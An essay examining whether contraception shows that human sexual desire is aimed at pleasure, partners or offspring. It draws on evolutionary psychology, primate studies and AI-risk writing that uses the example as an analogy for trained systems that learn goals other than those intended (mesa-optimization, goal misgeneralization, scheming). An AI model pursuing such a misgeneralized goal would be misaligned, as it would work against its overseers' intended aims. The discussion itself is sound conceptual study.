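# Contraception and what the human sex drive is aimed at

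## The contraception example and the question it raises

Contraception is the deliberate prevention of pregnancy, whether by a device such as the condom, a drug such as the pill, surgery, or the timing of intercourse. Many people use it to have sex without having children. This interests writers on evolution because natural selection, which works through reproduction, shaped human sexual desire. In the past two decades, writers on artificial intelligence have also cited contraception as a known case of a selection process producing minds that want something other than what it selected for.

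In its usual form the argument has three lines:

1. Throughout human prehistory, natural selection favoured traits that led to reproduction, and sexual desire is one of those traits.
2. People today act on that desire and block conception.
3. So the minds that selection produced do not want what selection favoured.

Writers on AI then add that a system trained for one thing may likewise end up wanting another. Few people dispute the second line. The third is harder to assess than it looks, because "want" and "what selection favoured" can each mean several things, and not everyone who repeats the argument uses them in the same sense.

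### How the argument reached AI

An early popular version of the argument was only about people. The psychologist Steven Pinker aimed it at fellow Darwinians in *Against Nature*, a 1997 *Discover* essay. Sociobiologists of the 1970s had described the brain as a fitness maximizer, an organ that works to get as many copies as possible of its owner's genes into later generations. Pinker replied that everyday behavior refutes this. People use contraception, adopt unrelated children, take vows of celibacy and watch pornography when they could be looking for a mate. He found it strained to explain such behavior by hidden benefits, such as the extra time celibate people might have to raise nieces and nephews.

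Pinker credited the anthropologists Donald Symons and John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides with the way out, which was to deny that gene-centred evolution ever predicted fitness maximizers. Selection can influence behaviour only by shaping the brain, and it did most of that shaping among nomadic foragers who had no effective contraception.

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, asks why there are no creatures that care only about spreading their genes. Such a creature would have sex only to reproduce, would see no point in sex with birth control, and would give up sweets as soon as they did more harm than good. Yudkowsky answers that brains that learned from pleasure and pain existed for millions of years before any brain could plan far ahead, and that when planning did appear, brains used it to get more of the old pleasures. Soares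 (2015) adds in *The Value Learning Problem* that people keep their preferences when they understand the process that made them. For example, finding out why sex is pleasurable does not lead people to conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

The example's technical vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a search process that selects systems by some criterion a base optimizer, and a system that itself searches among plans by its own criterion a mesa-optimizer. In their analogy, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are the mesa-optimizers. As a possible example of the two criteria diverging, they give the decision not to have children, which is broader than contraception. They add in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny.

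That caution is missing from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. It treats humans as the only available case of an outer optimization process producing general intelligence. Yudkowsky says that farming left the old tie between human behaviour and reproduction intact, and that the tie broke much later, when contraception arrived in a burst of technology that was very fast by the standards of natural selection. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) is more guarded. It notes that people sometimes cite "certain types of condom use" as an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. Carlsmith leaves open how good an example it is.

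Yudkowsky and Soares brought the evolutionary argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and they return to birth control in its online supplement. The argument also appears in teaching material. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, notes from an undergraduate course in London, Hanada (2026) calls humanity "a famous example" of the problem and cites contraception and the taste for sweet food. Hanada disclaims any originality, so the passage is fairly good evidence that the example has become standard.

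These writers agree that people do not, as a rule, pursue the spread of their genes, but they give different answers about what people pursue instead. Carlsmith mentions pleasure and status, while Hanada mentions pleasure, love and curiosity. Pinker gives two answers in one essay. He first says that our goals concern health, lovers, children and friends, then says in the last paragraph that people pursue satisfying thoughts and feelings. These goals are different, because a parent who wants children and a parent who wants the feeling that children bring would choose differently if a drug supplied the feeling alone. The difference matters a good deal to anyone who asks what the sex drive is aimed at, though it hardly mattered to a critic of 1970s sociobiology, since either answer refutes the view that people are fitness maximizers.

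### Fitness, function, reward, goal and proxy

Selection tends to increase inclusive genetic fitness ("fitness" from here on), which is how well an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Because helping relatives counts, fitness is not simply the number of children an individual has. On average, a child carries half of a parent's variable genes, and a niece carries a quarter of an aunt's. A woman whose help lets her sister raise two more daughters therefore spreads her own genes as much as if she had raised one more child herself.

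The taste for sugar is the usual example for teaching the other terms, because it has the same structure as the sexual case and people argue about it less.

A trait's *function* is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. The function of our liking for sweet things is to get energy-rich food into the body. Pinker points out that when food shortages were a constant threat, nobody could get too much of such food.

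A *reward* is an inner signal, such as pleasure, that reinforces behaviour. Here it is the pleasant taste. *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why an animal needs one. Most animals cannot foresee that food eaten in autumn will keep them alive through winter and let them breed in spring, so a signal that depends on this sequence would come far too late for them to learn from. A good taste comes at once, so an animal can learn from it which foods to look for.

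A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent represents and adjusts its behaviour to bring about. Someone who wants cake, finds the tin empty and walks to the shop has a goal, but we could watch the whole trip and still not know what it is. It could be the cake, the taste, a full stomach, or a guest's good opinion. The goal also need not be the reward. Past pleasure may have taught someone to seek out cake without making pleasure the goal.

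A *proxy* is something that reliably accompanied the selected outcome in past conditions but may not accompany it in new ones. Sweetness accompanied calories as long as sweet food meant fruit or honey. According to AI Frontiers' summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book argues that selection produced people who enjoy the taste of sugar rather than people with a built-in desire for calories, and that their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies no energy.

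Sucralose and sugar illustrate different points, though they often appear together as if they made the same one. Sucralose separates sweetness from calories. Sugar still provides calories, but more calories no longer help a well-fed person.

Pleasure led people to intercourse, intercourse led to conception, conception led to a child, and a child who lived to have children passed on the parents' genes. People can now separate nearly all of these steps. Pornography offers some of the pleasure without a partner, contraception allows intercourse without conception, and adoption gives people a child without their genes. In *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the personality unchanged. They expect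 that parents would, after some hesitation, come to want it for their children, and they infer that people like having children but do not care about propagating DNA.

Their prediction is a plausible guess about a technology that does not exist. It also addresses a different question from the contraception example. If parents would accept the treatment, that is evidence that people do not have fitness as a goal. Contraception bears on the more immediate question of whether people who have sex want it to lead to conception. A couple on the pill might accept the DNA treatment or refuse it.

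The conclusion about fitness also follows from a quicker argument that doesn't involve contraception. *Thou Art Godshatter* notes that no human being had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. A goal, in the sense used here, is something the agent represents, so nobody before then can have had fitness as a goal. The same argument can't rule out children as a goal, because people have had the idea of a child, and presumably some idea of where children come from, for much longer, and many have wanted one.

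### Why a trait evolved and how it works now

Biologists distinguish two kinds of explanation for why an animal does something. An ultimate explanation describes how the trait helped the animal's ancestors leave descendants. A proximate explanation describes what is happening in the animal now, including its hormones, perceptions, feelings and, if it has any, its intentions. Both can be true of the same act. For example, a man may fall asleep both because sleep restored his ancestors and because it is late and he is bored.

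A thing can have a function without having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in a bottle, so the cap has a purpose, but nothing inside the cap is searching for anything. They suggest that most plants are like this too. Human brains do plan, which raises the further question of what that planning is aimed at, and the ultimate explanation cannot answer this alone.

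Educated people easily confuse the function of a desire with its goal. Pinker quotes the linguist Derek Bickerton, who wrote in a book review that birds which mate outside the pair usually aim to make babies, whereas human adulterers usually try to avoid them. Pinker replies that the birds are only trying to have sex, and that the desire for sex spread because it led to babies. Bickerton had mistaken the function of the birds' desire for their goal. The correction is convincing for birds because they almost certainly do not know what mating leads to, but it cannot simply be applied to people, who do know.

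The common phrase "sex is a proxy for reproduction" invites the same mistake, because it has two meanings.

The claim that sex is a proxy for reproduction can describe the function of the sex drive. Sex reliably led to offspring, so selection preserved the desire for sex, and nobody had to be thinking about offspring for this to happen. On this reading, the proxy relation is a fact about the evolutionary history of the species.

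It can also describe a person's goal, as when an employer who wants capable staff uses diplomas as a sign of ability. If forged diplomas become common, the employer stops relying on them. Similarly, someone who valued sex only as a means to offspring would lose interest in any sex that could not lead to conception. People who use contraception still have sex, even though they know conception is unlikely and have deliberately made it so. This is strong evidence against the claim that people have sex only as a means to offspring. It is not evidence against the claim about function, which isn't about intentions. It also doesn't show that these people have no wish for children, since they may want them next year, or want only two.

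A toy case from Hubinger and colleagues helps show how much the contraception example can prove. They imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and that scores a point for reaching a door. Its scores would have been the same if the point were for reaching something red, so we can't tell from its training record whether it learned to pursue doors or red things. We could find out by watching where it goes in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors.

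In the standard argument, contraception plays the role of the blue door. Sex and conception had always gone together, technology separated them, and people pursued sex. But human life has more candidate goals than the maze's two. Contraception removes conception and leaves nearly everything else about sex in place, including the pleasure, the partner and whatever passes between the two people, so it cannot by itself show which of these people were after. Unlike the maze example, the human case is also complicated by the fact that a drive is only one part of a person. The drive may be aimed at something different from what the whole person, who has a job, a mortgage and perhaps three children already, would say they want.

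Four readings of the example are in circulation, and some of them can be true together:

1. The goal was always sex and its pleasure, and offspring followed without anyone needing to want them.
2. The goal includes closeness to a partner, which sex also evolved to create and maintain, so that contracepted sex still achieves part of what the drive is for.
3. The drive is aimed at reproduction itself, and contraception is a new technology that diverts it from its object.
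4. Wanting children is a desire separate from wanting sex, and contraception can serve it by letting people choose when to have children and how many.

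## The view that people wanted sex and never offspring

On this reading, a couple who use contraception get everything they sexually desired, because the desire was never for a child. In *Sage of Sex and Psyche*, an essay in memory of Donald Symons, Pinker (2025) argues that the situations that arouse people resemble, on the surface, those in which their ancestors conceived, and that being on the pill doesn't change this resemblance. That is why contraception "is not a turnoff". It is also why sperm banks have no trouble with what Pinker calls "reverse embezzlement", presumably men sneaking in to leave their sperm. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes could hardly find an easier way to do it.

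Holders of this view rely on an argument about what any mind could do and on an argument about what most animals know.

### Why no mind could run on one rule

In 1988 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social arrangements within a species might come from a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", which gives different results in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) quote this suggestion in *The Past Explains the Present* to oppose it. They accept that such a rule can be useful for building models, but object that biologists had begun to take it literally, treating a "goal" that people loosely attribute to evolution as a goal inside the animal.

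In *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*, Cosmides and Tooby (1995) consider what would happen if an animal really did follow such a rule. To choose between two actions, the animal would have to measure which one does more for its fitness. But fitness depends on gene copies in later generations, which nobody can perceive when choosing. They therefore make the rule easier to apply by changing it to "choose whatever will give you more grandchildren by the end of your life". Then they ask how someone with only this rule would decide between eating fruit and eating faeces.

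A person whose only guide was a general rule to have as many descendants as possible could not learn what to eat by trial and error. Someone who eats faeces and ends up with four grandchildren never learns how many there would have been on a diet of fruit. Copying other people works only if those people have already solved the problem. Comparing other people's diets with their numbers of grandchildren would not solve it either, because diet would be one of countless differences between them, and the results would arrive two generations late. Anyone who avoids faeces because they smell disgusting is relying on a mechanism that selection built for food in particular, rather than on the general rule. Nothing smells bad in itself, and dung flies find the same smell attractive.

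The same difficulty comes up in sex. Suppose someone following the rule had somehow discovered that intercourse produces offspring. They would still have to work out whether to have intercourse at every opportunity. Mating with close relatives greatly reduces fitness, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn this from a single life. A woman who sleeps with a relative and later loses the baby could as easily blame the man's eye colour, the time of day or anything else she did in those months. Even if she identified kinship as the cause, she would not know how far to apply the lesson. Avoiding relatives altogether would be a mistake, because helping them spreads the genes she shares with them, but she should keep away from them when she has a contagious illness. Kinship matters in all these cases, but what counts as an error differs between them, and the only common measure of error is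 fitness itself.

A general rule for maximizing descendants would also require comparing indefinitely many options. A person facing a charging tiger could smile at it, turn a cartwheel or sing, and under such a rule would have to estimate the expected number of grandchildren from each action. A mechanism that evolved for dealing with predators limits the options to running, fighting and hiding.

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, sums this up with a comparison borrowed from Paul Turke, the anthropologist he is arguing against. A mind that contained only Dunbar's rule would be like a chess program whose only instruction is "win". Such a program could not make its first move. It needs the rules for moving the pieces and things it can assess now that tend to go with winning much later, such as who has more pieces or whose king is exposed. Symons's argument requires only that "win"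 on its own produces no moves, which holds even if a program with all of this both executes its instructions and plays to win.

The argument from contraception seems decisive against the idea that the human mind follows only a rule to maximize reproductive fitness. Nobody in this literature has described how such a mind would work.

The argument has less force against a more modest desire, such as the desire to have a child. This is very different from a desire to maximize grandchildren, because a baby arrives nine months after sex and its parents can see that they have one. Cosmides and Tooby's own theory allows for such a desire, since they hold that people have many separate motivations, including some about how much to care for a sick child. The argument therefore shows that selection had to work through specific desires, but not which ones. Sexual desire is an obvious candidate, and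 a desire for children could be another.

### What selection could build instead

In a footnote, Cosmides and Tooby summarize their alternative: "Organisms are adaptation executors, and not fitness pursuers." An adaptation executor runs mechanisms that served fitness in the past, without having fitness as a goal. They compare behaviour with digestion. Selection produced the teeth, saliva, acid-filled stomach and absorptive gut that people use to digest food. It also produced the mechanisms for choosing food, avoiding predators and picking mates that generate their behaviour.

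Symons's example of such a mechanism is men's attraction to young women. He hypothesizes that men evolved to be most attracted, other things being equal, to the physical features typical of a woman who had recently become fertile and had not yet borne a child. This requires that ancestral men varied in their preferences, partly for genetic reasons, and that men with this preference left more descendants because of it. Since men can't see age itself, they could only have evolved to respond to visible features that reliably went with age over a long stretch of the past, such as skin texture or facial proportions.

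Contraception changes the cues men respond to as well as whether sex leads to children. Symons points out that women in societies with contraception typically look youthful for much longer than ancestral women did. If Symons's hypothesis is right, a man in such a society may respond strongly to a woman of forty because she has features that once marked a woman of twenty. His response works as it did in ancestral men, and her chance of conceiving or use of the pill affects it only by changing something he can perceive or believes.

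Symons also objects to describing behaviour that fails to spread genes as "off track". He argues that no part of the human mind has the job of maximizing fitness in general, so a person who has no children does not depart from the species' design the way a six-fingered hand does. On this view, contraception does not make the sex drive malfunction, because the drive never included an instruction to reproduce.

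Symons treats conditions unlike the ancestral ones as natural experiments, because behaviour in them can fail to be adaptive. He cites the ethnographer Robert Bailey's report on the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently got tobacco and cannabis. Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that would last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to have wives. Symons sees no reason to look for a hidden reproductive benefit. The interesting question is what these drugs act on in the brain. Contraception is a milder experiment on the sex drive, since it lets us see whether people still want intercourse when conception is prevented.

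### Mating without knowing

An animal with no idea of conception cannot have it as a goal, however well its behaviour serves that end. Pinker made this point about birds. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth extends it to every species except humans in the Scientific American article *What Animals Know about Where Babies Come From*.

Dunsworth admits that no research has tested directly whether animals understand reproduction, so she argues from what understanding it would require. First, an animal would have to reason about causes it can't observe. The primatologist Daniel Povinelli found that some chimpanzees could learn to sort objects by the effort of lifting them, but did no better than chance when they had to sort objects without lifting them first. An animal would also have to discover the link between sex and birth for itself or learn it from others, and no species but humans has a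 language that could convey it. Finally, it would have to connect two events that are months apart. Apes do plan, and one chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo hides piles of rocks to throw at visitors, but researchers have observed them planning only hours or a few days ahead.

Some animal behaviour looks as if it depends on knowing that sex produces offspring. A male gorilla who takes over a group often kills the infants his rival fathered and then mates with their mothers. Dunsworth explains this without assuming that the male wants descendants. Males who behaved this way left more descendants, so any inherited tendency to do it spread. The male loses the urge by the time his own infants arrive, perhaps because of hormones, and he doesn't need to know that they are his.

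The evidence is indirect, and failing to find abstract reasoning in apes does not prove that they have none. But Dunsworth's conclusion seems very likely to be right. It implies that our ancestors were mating long before any of them could have understood why babies came. Their sexual desire must have worked then without containing any idea of offspring, and people inherited it from them.

Humans did eventually learn that sex makes babies. Wheat and Tares' *Sex Makes Babies* (2017) quotes an *Aeon* essay in which Dunsworth and Anne Buchanan write that "no species knowingly has sex for procreation except us". They call this knowledge "reproductive consciousness" and suggest that it was a turning point for the species. Nobody seems able to date it, and Dunsworth's *Scientific American* article places it only "somewhere along the line". People also didn't learn everything at once. Dunsworth's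 *Surprise! Semen Is Required* lists an eighteenth-century experiment that put a frog in tiny pants as one of the steps towards solving the puzzle.

Once people understood where babies came from, a person who wanted a baby could pursue sex for that reason, and any inherited tendency to want babies could have begun to affect conception. The date of this discovery matters because it determines how long selection could have favored that tendency. A few hundred generations may have been too few for selection to have much effect, but ten thousand would have given a specific desire for children plenty of time to spread.

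Dunsworth also lists what apes might do if someone could teach them how reproduction works. Those that wanted young might collect semen and insert it by hand. Females that did not want young might hide during their fertile days, or try to end a pregnancy that a male had forced on them. People do all of these things, so by her test some people do act with conception in mind, either to cause it or to prevent it. Contraception is an example, since people can't set out to prevent something they don't know about.

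The Aka, foragers in the Congo Basin, are a difficult case for the view that people have sex only for its own sake. According to *Why Have Sex?*, Aka couples told the anthropologists Barry and Bonnie Hewlett that frequent sex was hard work, which they did because they wanted as many babies as possible. People's accounts of their own motives can be wrong, and the Aka may enjoy sex more than this suggests, but they describe offspring as the goal and sex as the means. The claim that offspring are never the goal is well supported for other animals and for the origin of the drive, but much less so for people who know that sex can produce children.

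### If contraceptives had grown on trees

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker argues that selection gave people a fear of snakes and heights but not of contraceptives because our ancestors never encountered contraceptives. He suggests that if trees on the ancestral savanna had borne birth-control pills, people might now fear those trees as they fear poisonous spiders.

The counterfactual follows from Cosmides and Tooby's general account, in which how well an animal is adapted to a situation depends on how often its ancestors met it, over how long a period, and how much it affected their fitness. A plant that made women infertile would have greatly reduced their fitness. Women who disliked it even slightly would have had more children than women who ate it freely, and after enough generations nearly everyone would have descended from the women who disliked it.

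Something like this may have happened. Symons describes Margie Profet's hypothesis that the nausea and food aversions of early pregnancy protect the embryo while its organs form, by making the mother avoid foods with the bitter or pungent tastes that toxins often have. Symons notes that it was not yet known whether pregnancy sickness occurs in all peoples. If Profet is right, selection dealt with plants that threatened reproduction by changing how they taste to pregnant women, who did not need to know about toxins or embryos.

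The imaginary people in Pinker's example would fear a particular tree. That fear would not make them want children, and they might happily use condoms, which look nothing like the tree. So the example supports the view that selection works by adding specific responses. It also explains why we can learn so little from people's lack of natural revulsion at the pill. They lack it because of what happened to grow on the savanna, and they would lack it whether or not they also wanted children.

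A separate fear for each contraceptive works only if there are few of them and each has a recognizable look or taste. If ancestral people had known dozens of ways to avoid conception, including some that involved no object, selection could hardly have built an aversion to every one. A strong desire for children would have countered them all, at least in a species that knew how children are conceived. This is speculation, but it shows that the responses selection adds need not all be as narrow as a fear of trees. In a species that can plan, one of them might be a desire for children.

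### Yudkowsky's and Soares's versions

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* brought the evolutionary psychologists' phrase to a new audience. In its toaster example, the intention to make toast belongs to the designer and is not in the toaster, which won't reshape itself if someone tries to push in a whole loaf. Yudkowsky argues similarly that the history of the taste for sugar explains the taste but is not part of it. Applied to sex, this means that reproduction explains why people have the desire but is not part of the desire itself.

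Soares argues for this view with a series of hypothetical offers. In one, someone proposes to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that serves the same evolutionary purpose better, steering you towards safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that this would put off potential mates, the person will make you just attractive enough to compensate. A fitness maximizer would accept at once, but Soares expects that you would not. In a harsher version, the person offers to kill you and use your atoms to build something that will spread your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A fitness maximizer should regard this as close to the best offer anyone could make.

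Few people would accept the same offer for sex, exchanging sexual desire for a module that arranged conceptions efficiently and without any feeling, even if it guaranteed them more children. That suggests that people value sex for something besides the children it produces.

Soares argues only that people do not maximize fitness, which is a weaker claim than the view that they wanted sex and never offspring. He grants that many people care a great deal about having children and about the children they have, and he sees no conflict between this and his thesis. He also concedes that no small change to human psychology would dramatically increase a person's fitness, since selection would probably have produced it already. The offers in his examples therefore have to involve large and strange changes, and people may refuse them partly because they are strange. The offers still show that people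 will not trade everything else for fitness. But a parent of three who would refuse to die for the sake of more descendants may still have wanted all three children.

Symons observes that most people have far fewer children than they could, and that they are aware of this because they know couples of ordinary means who have more. This is good evidence that people are not trying to have as many children as possible. It doesn't show that they never want children, because someone who stops at two may have wanted two.

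### Wanting the pleasure and wanting the sex

The slogan that people want sex and not offspring can mean that they want pleasure and seek sex to get it, or that they want sex itself, which gives them pleasure when they get it. Writers in this camp often slide between the two, as Pinker does in his 1997 essay *Sage of Sex and Psyche*. He quotes Symons as saying that the immediate goal of mental activity "always is the attainment of emotional states", which is a very general form of the pleasure claim. But he also reports an argument by Symons about beauty that supports the second reading.

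Many things look attractive because they are likely to be pleasant. A plump red berry looks good because it will taste sweet, and cashmere looks good because it will feel soft. A beautiful face arouses sexual desire, but there is no reason to think that its owner is a more skilled lover. Symons concludes that beauty indicates, or used to indicate, the chance of conceiving a healthy child, which lies outside immediate experience. People want beautiful partners, but not because they have learned to expect more pleasure from sex with them.

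A defender of the pleasure claim could answer that sex with a beautiful person is more pleasant because people enjoy being with someone they find beautiful. This may well be true, but the extra enjoyment depends on an attraction that was already there. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, based an argument on this kind of dependence.

Butler's argument, published in *Fifteen Sermons* in 1726, was a reply to the view that everyone, in everything they do, is really seeking their own happiness. He replied that particular desires are for particular things outside us, as hunger is for food and ambition is for honour. People get pleasure from obtaining these things because they wanted them. Someone with no desire for honour would get no pleasure from receiving it. So the desire must come before the pleasure, and it cannot have been a desire for that pleasure.

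By this argument, pleasure can always accompany the satisfaction of sexual desire without being what is desired. A man who has longed for a particular woman is delighted when she returns his interest. He is delighted because he already wanted her, and it would be odd to call her a means to delight. His goal is the woman, or sex with her, and pleasure is the reward for reaching it.

Butler's argument doesn't cover every pleasure. Some sensations are pleasant whether or not anyone wanted them beforehand, as when a child likes sugar at the first taste. Orgasm is probably more like this than like receiving an honour. Once people have felt a pleasant sensation, they can seek it again for its own sake. The people on Pinker's list who go without food to buy heroin are presumably after what the drug makes them feel, and the Efe who walk nine hours for tobacco may be too. So Butler shows that desire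 need not aim at pleasure, but some sexual desire still may.

People would use contraception whether they wanted only the pleasure of sex or also wanted a partner, so its use doesn't show how much of the desire is for pleasure. A better test is what people do when they can have the pleasure without a partner. If pleasure were the whole goal, masturbation would be a nearly complete substitute for intercourse, and a drug that gave the same sensations more strongly would be better than either. Many people do masturbate, often with pornography, which suggests that pleasure is part of what they want. But they also put a great deal of time and money into finding another person, and risk their pride, even though solitary pleasure is free and immediate. Someone who wanted only the sensation would have little reason to do this, or to care whether the other person wanted them back.

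## The view that sex also evolved to bond partners

A woman can conceive on only about six days of each menstrual cycle. If a couple had sex equally often on every day of a 28-day cycle, nearly four-fifths of it would fall on days when she could not conceive, even without counting sex during pregnancy or after menopause. Discover's *Sex and the Female Agenda* notes that most human copulations involve a woman who can't conceive at the time.

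Perhaps selection kept people having sex on infertile days because sex had another benefit, such as holding a couple together. If so, a couple on the pill would be having sex when conception is unlikely, as couples always have for most of the month. Their sex could still have one of the effects for which it evolved.

That is a claim about function, and it takes further evidence to show that closeness is also part of the goal.

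### Sex outside the fertile days

Extended sexuality is biologists' term for sexual activity at times when conception is impossible. Most mammals have little of it. Females mate during estrus, a short period around ovulation, and in some species they can't mate at any other time. *On the evolution of sexual receptivity in female primates* (Rooker and Gavrilets, 2020) gives the example of galagos, small nocturnal primates whose vagina is sealed outside the receptive period. After losing their ovaries, female galagos attack males that try to mate with them, whereas female monkeys and apes still copulate.

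Most monkeys and apes have some extended sexuality, though the amount varies widely. Gorillas rarely mate on the infertile days of the cycle, but they do mate when pregnant. Bonobos and humans are receptive throughout. Gangestad and Dinh (2022), in *Women's Estrus and Extended Sexuality*, call women extreme examples of a trait that most female monkeys and apes share.

They also report the primatologist Alan Dixson's argument that the trait arose about 50 million years ago in an early ancestor of the monkeys and apes, since nearly all monkeys and apes have it and lemurs and their relatives don't. If so, human couples cannot be the reason it began, though they could still be the reason women have so much more of it than gorillas do.

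Infertile sex needs some explanation because it has disadvantages. *Comparable Overall Copulation Rates Yet Rank‐Biased Access to Likely Fertile Females*, a 2026 study of bonobos, lists lost time and energy, injuries from aggressive males, and infections. The most mundane explanation is that people can't tell which days are fertile, so a couple must have sex often in order to conceive at all. Conception would still be the function of sex even if most of it failed, just as reproduction is the function of a tree's seeds even though most never grow. This may well partly explain how often people have sex, but not why they have it late in pregnancy, when both partners know the woman can't conceive.

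### What females could gain

In some species, females may gain almost nothing from sex on infertile days. Female rhesus macaques and common marmosets rarely initiate it on those days but often accept it, and Gangestad and Dinh suggest that giving in may be better for them than repeatedly fighting off persistent males.

Other females seek out sex when they are infertile, and the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy proposed that some of them do it to confuse paternity. A male who has never mated with a female cannot be the father of her infant, and he may gain by killing it, since she will stop nursing and become fertile again sooner. In some primate species, infanticide accounts for up to 64 percent of infant deaths. If she has mated with every male in the group, any of them might be the father. A female who mates with many males on infertile days but is choosy on fertile ones can protect her infant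 and still influence who fathers it. Hanuman langurs and orangutans may do this.

Gangestad and Dinh doubt that this explanation applies to women. Females that confuse paternity tend to use swellings or special calls to attract many males in the days around ovulation, without revealing the exact day, but women have no such signal.

A female might also get food or protection from the males she mates with. Symons (1979), in *The Evolution of Human Sexuality*, proposed something like this for our ancestors. Female chimpanzees get more meat from males during estrus, and once men hunted regularly, women who were willing to have sex at any time might have got more meat too.

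Rooker and Gavrilets tested both ideas in a computer simulation. Each simulated female inherits a number of days on which she will mate, and the number of offspring she leaves depends on this sum:

*fitness = baseline + father's genetic quality + average non-genetic quality of all her mates ± effect of infanticide − cost of visible signs of ovulation − cost of receptivity*

A male's non-genetic quality covers benefits such as food and protection. Mutations occasionally added or removed a receptive day, and each simulation ran for 100,000 generations. The receptive period grew longer when infanticide had larger effects. It also grew when males' non-genetic benefits counted for more, even without infanticide, because a male's food is useful to a female on any day, while his genes are useful only on days when she might conceive. Under favourable conditions, the receptive period grew to fill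 the whole cycle.

The simulation shows that food and protection could have been enough to produce continuous receptivity, but not that they were, because Rooker and Gavrilets assumed the benefit in their model. The model also has no lasting couples, since males and females form new pairs each day. Trading sex for meat needn't involve a bond.

The proposal closest to bonding is that regular sex keeps a father helping. Gangestad and Dinh build it on a scenario by the anthropologist Beverly Strassmann. In her scenario, low-ranking males are the most likely to help raise their young because they have the least to gain from competing for more matings. A female who wanted a helper would benefit from having a child with one of them, but if males could see when she was fertile, dominant males would displace him on those days. Hiding ovulation prevents this, but it also hides the fertile days from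 the helper. He can be confident that the child is his only if he has had sex with her throughout the cycle and believes no other male has had sex with her. So infertile sex would reassure one male about paternity, whereas in Hrdy's account it misleads several.

Assamese macaques partly behave this way. Females mate as often on infertile days as on fertile ones, and although they mate with all the adult males, many of their copulations are with particular males they associate with long-term. Males recognize their own offspring at well above chance, apparently from their sexual history with the mother, and protect them from other males. The scenario is plausible for humans but largely untested, and Gangestad and Dinh acknowledge that it doesn't explain why women without a partner also have extended sexuality.

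A more specific version is that sex helps to repair a relationship when one partner's interest is fading. Nicholas Grebe and colleagues reasoned that if infertile sex evolved to keep a man's investment, a woman should initiate it most when she is more invested in the relationship than he is. They found this pattern in a study of 50 women. Gangestad, Dinh and colleagues later tested for a related pattern in 181 women, whose hormones they measured in up to four sessions over about a month. When a woman's hormones were typical of the infertile phase, her investment relative to her partner's did not predict how much she preferred him to other men. A further analysis did find that women who felt more passion than their partners were more drawn to them, compared with other men, when the women's estrogen was low. The researchers had labelled that analysis exploratory, so the result justifies another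 study but is weak evidence by itself. The evidence for repair in humans is therefore thin, though the idea remains attractive.

### Whether fertile and infertile sex have different triggers

These hypotheses disagree about what infertile sex is for. Gangestad and Dinh argue that, whichever is right, the purpose should show in what triggers desire. Sex on a fertile day may produce a child, so selection should have made a woman's desire at that time sensitive to who the father would be and whether it is a good time to have a child. On an infertile day neither matters directly, so desire should respond to signs that sex would bring its other benefits, for example signs that a valuable partner needs encouragement. Gangestad and Dinh call this dual sexuality.

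The rival view is that hormones raise and lower a single sex drive, which the same things arouse all month. Desire rises somewhat around ovulation on average, but this fits both views. Gangestad and Dinh compare it to traffic that flows into a city in the morning and out in the afternoon. People might travel this way because of their jobs, or because they naturally like city centres in daylight. If people who work nights travel the other way, the explanation must be their jobs. Likewise, to tell the two views of desire apart, researchers need to know whether a given circumstance affects a woman's desire differently on fertile and infertile days.

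The study of 181 women gives some sign that it does. When progesterone was low, as it is around ovulation, women strongly attached to their partners were more interested in them relative to other men, and initiated sex with them more. Weakly attached women became relatively more interested in other men. Gangestad and Dinh call these results provisional. The results also don't fit well with a strict division between fertile sex for conceiving and infertile sex for bonding. Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel had already found that women in strong relationships reported more intimate sex with their partners when they were fertile.

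Hormonal contraception keeps women in a hormonal state resembling the infertile second half of the cycle. If dual sexuality exists, a woman on the pill should therefore have the infertile kind of desire all month, while a woman whose partner uses condoms should keep alternating between the two kinds. Norwegian SciTech News (2016) describes a study of hundreds of heterosexual women by Grebe, Gangestad and two Norwegian colleagues. Among women in long-term relationships who used hormonal contraception, the more committed ones had more intercourse. This link was stronger for contraceptives with potent progesterone-like hormones and less estrogen, as one would expect if those hormones promote the kind of sex that maintains a relationship. But the women had not received their contraceptives at random, so other differences between them could also explain the stronger link.

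In a larger study, *Hormonal contraceptive use is associated with love intensity across 51 countries*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,224 women with partners to test whether those on hormonal contraception love their partners less. Despite the title, they found no clear link between current use and intimacy, passion, commitment or relationship satisfaction. Bonds between partners evidently don't depend on ovulation. But women who avoid hormones may rely on condoms, so we can't tell from this comparison whether sex with contraception bonds couples as well as sex that could lead to a child.

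### Symons's objection

Symons dismissed pair-bonding as an explanation of human sexuality. He compared asking why humans "pair-bond like gibbons" to Lewis Carroll's questions about why the sea is boiling hot and whether pigs have wings. Pinker, who quotes the remark, explains that Symons was reacting to the many sex researchers of the 1970s who believed that evolution works for the greater good and described human desire as an adaptation for monogamy.

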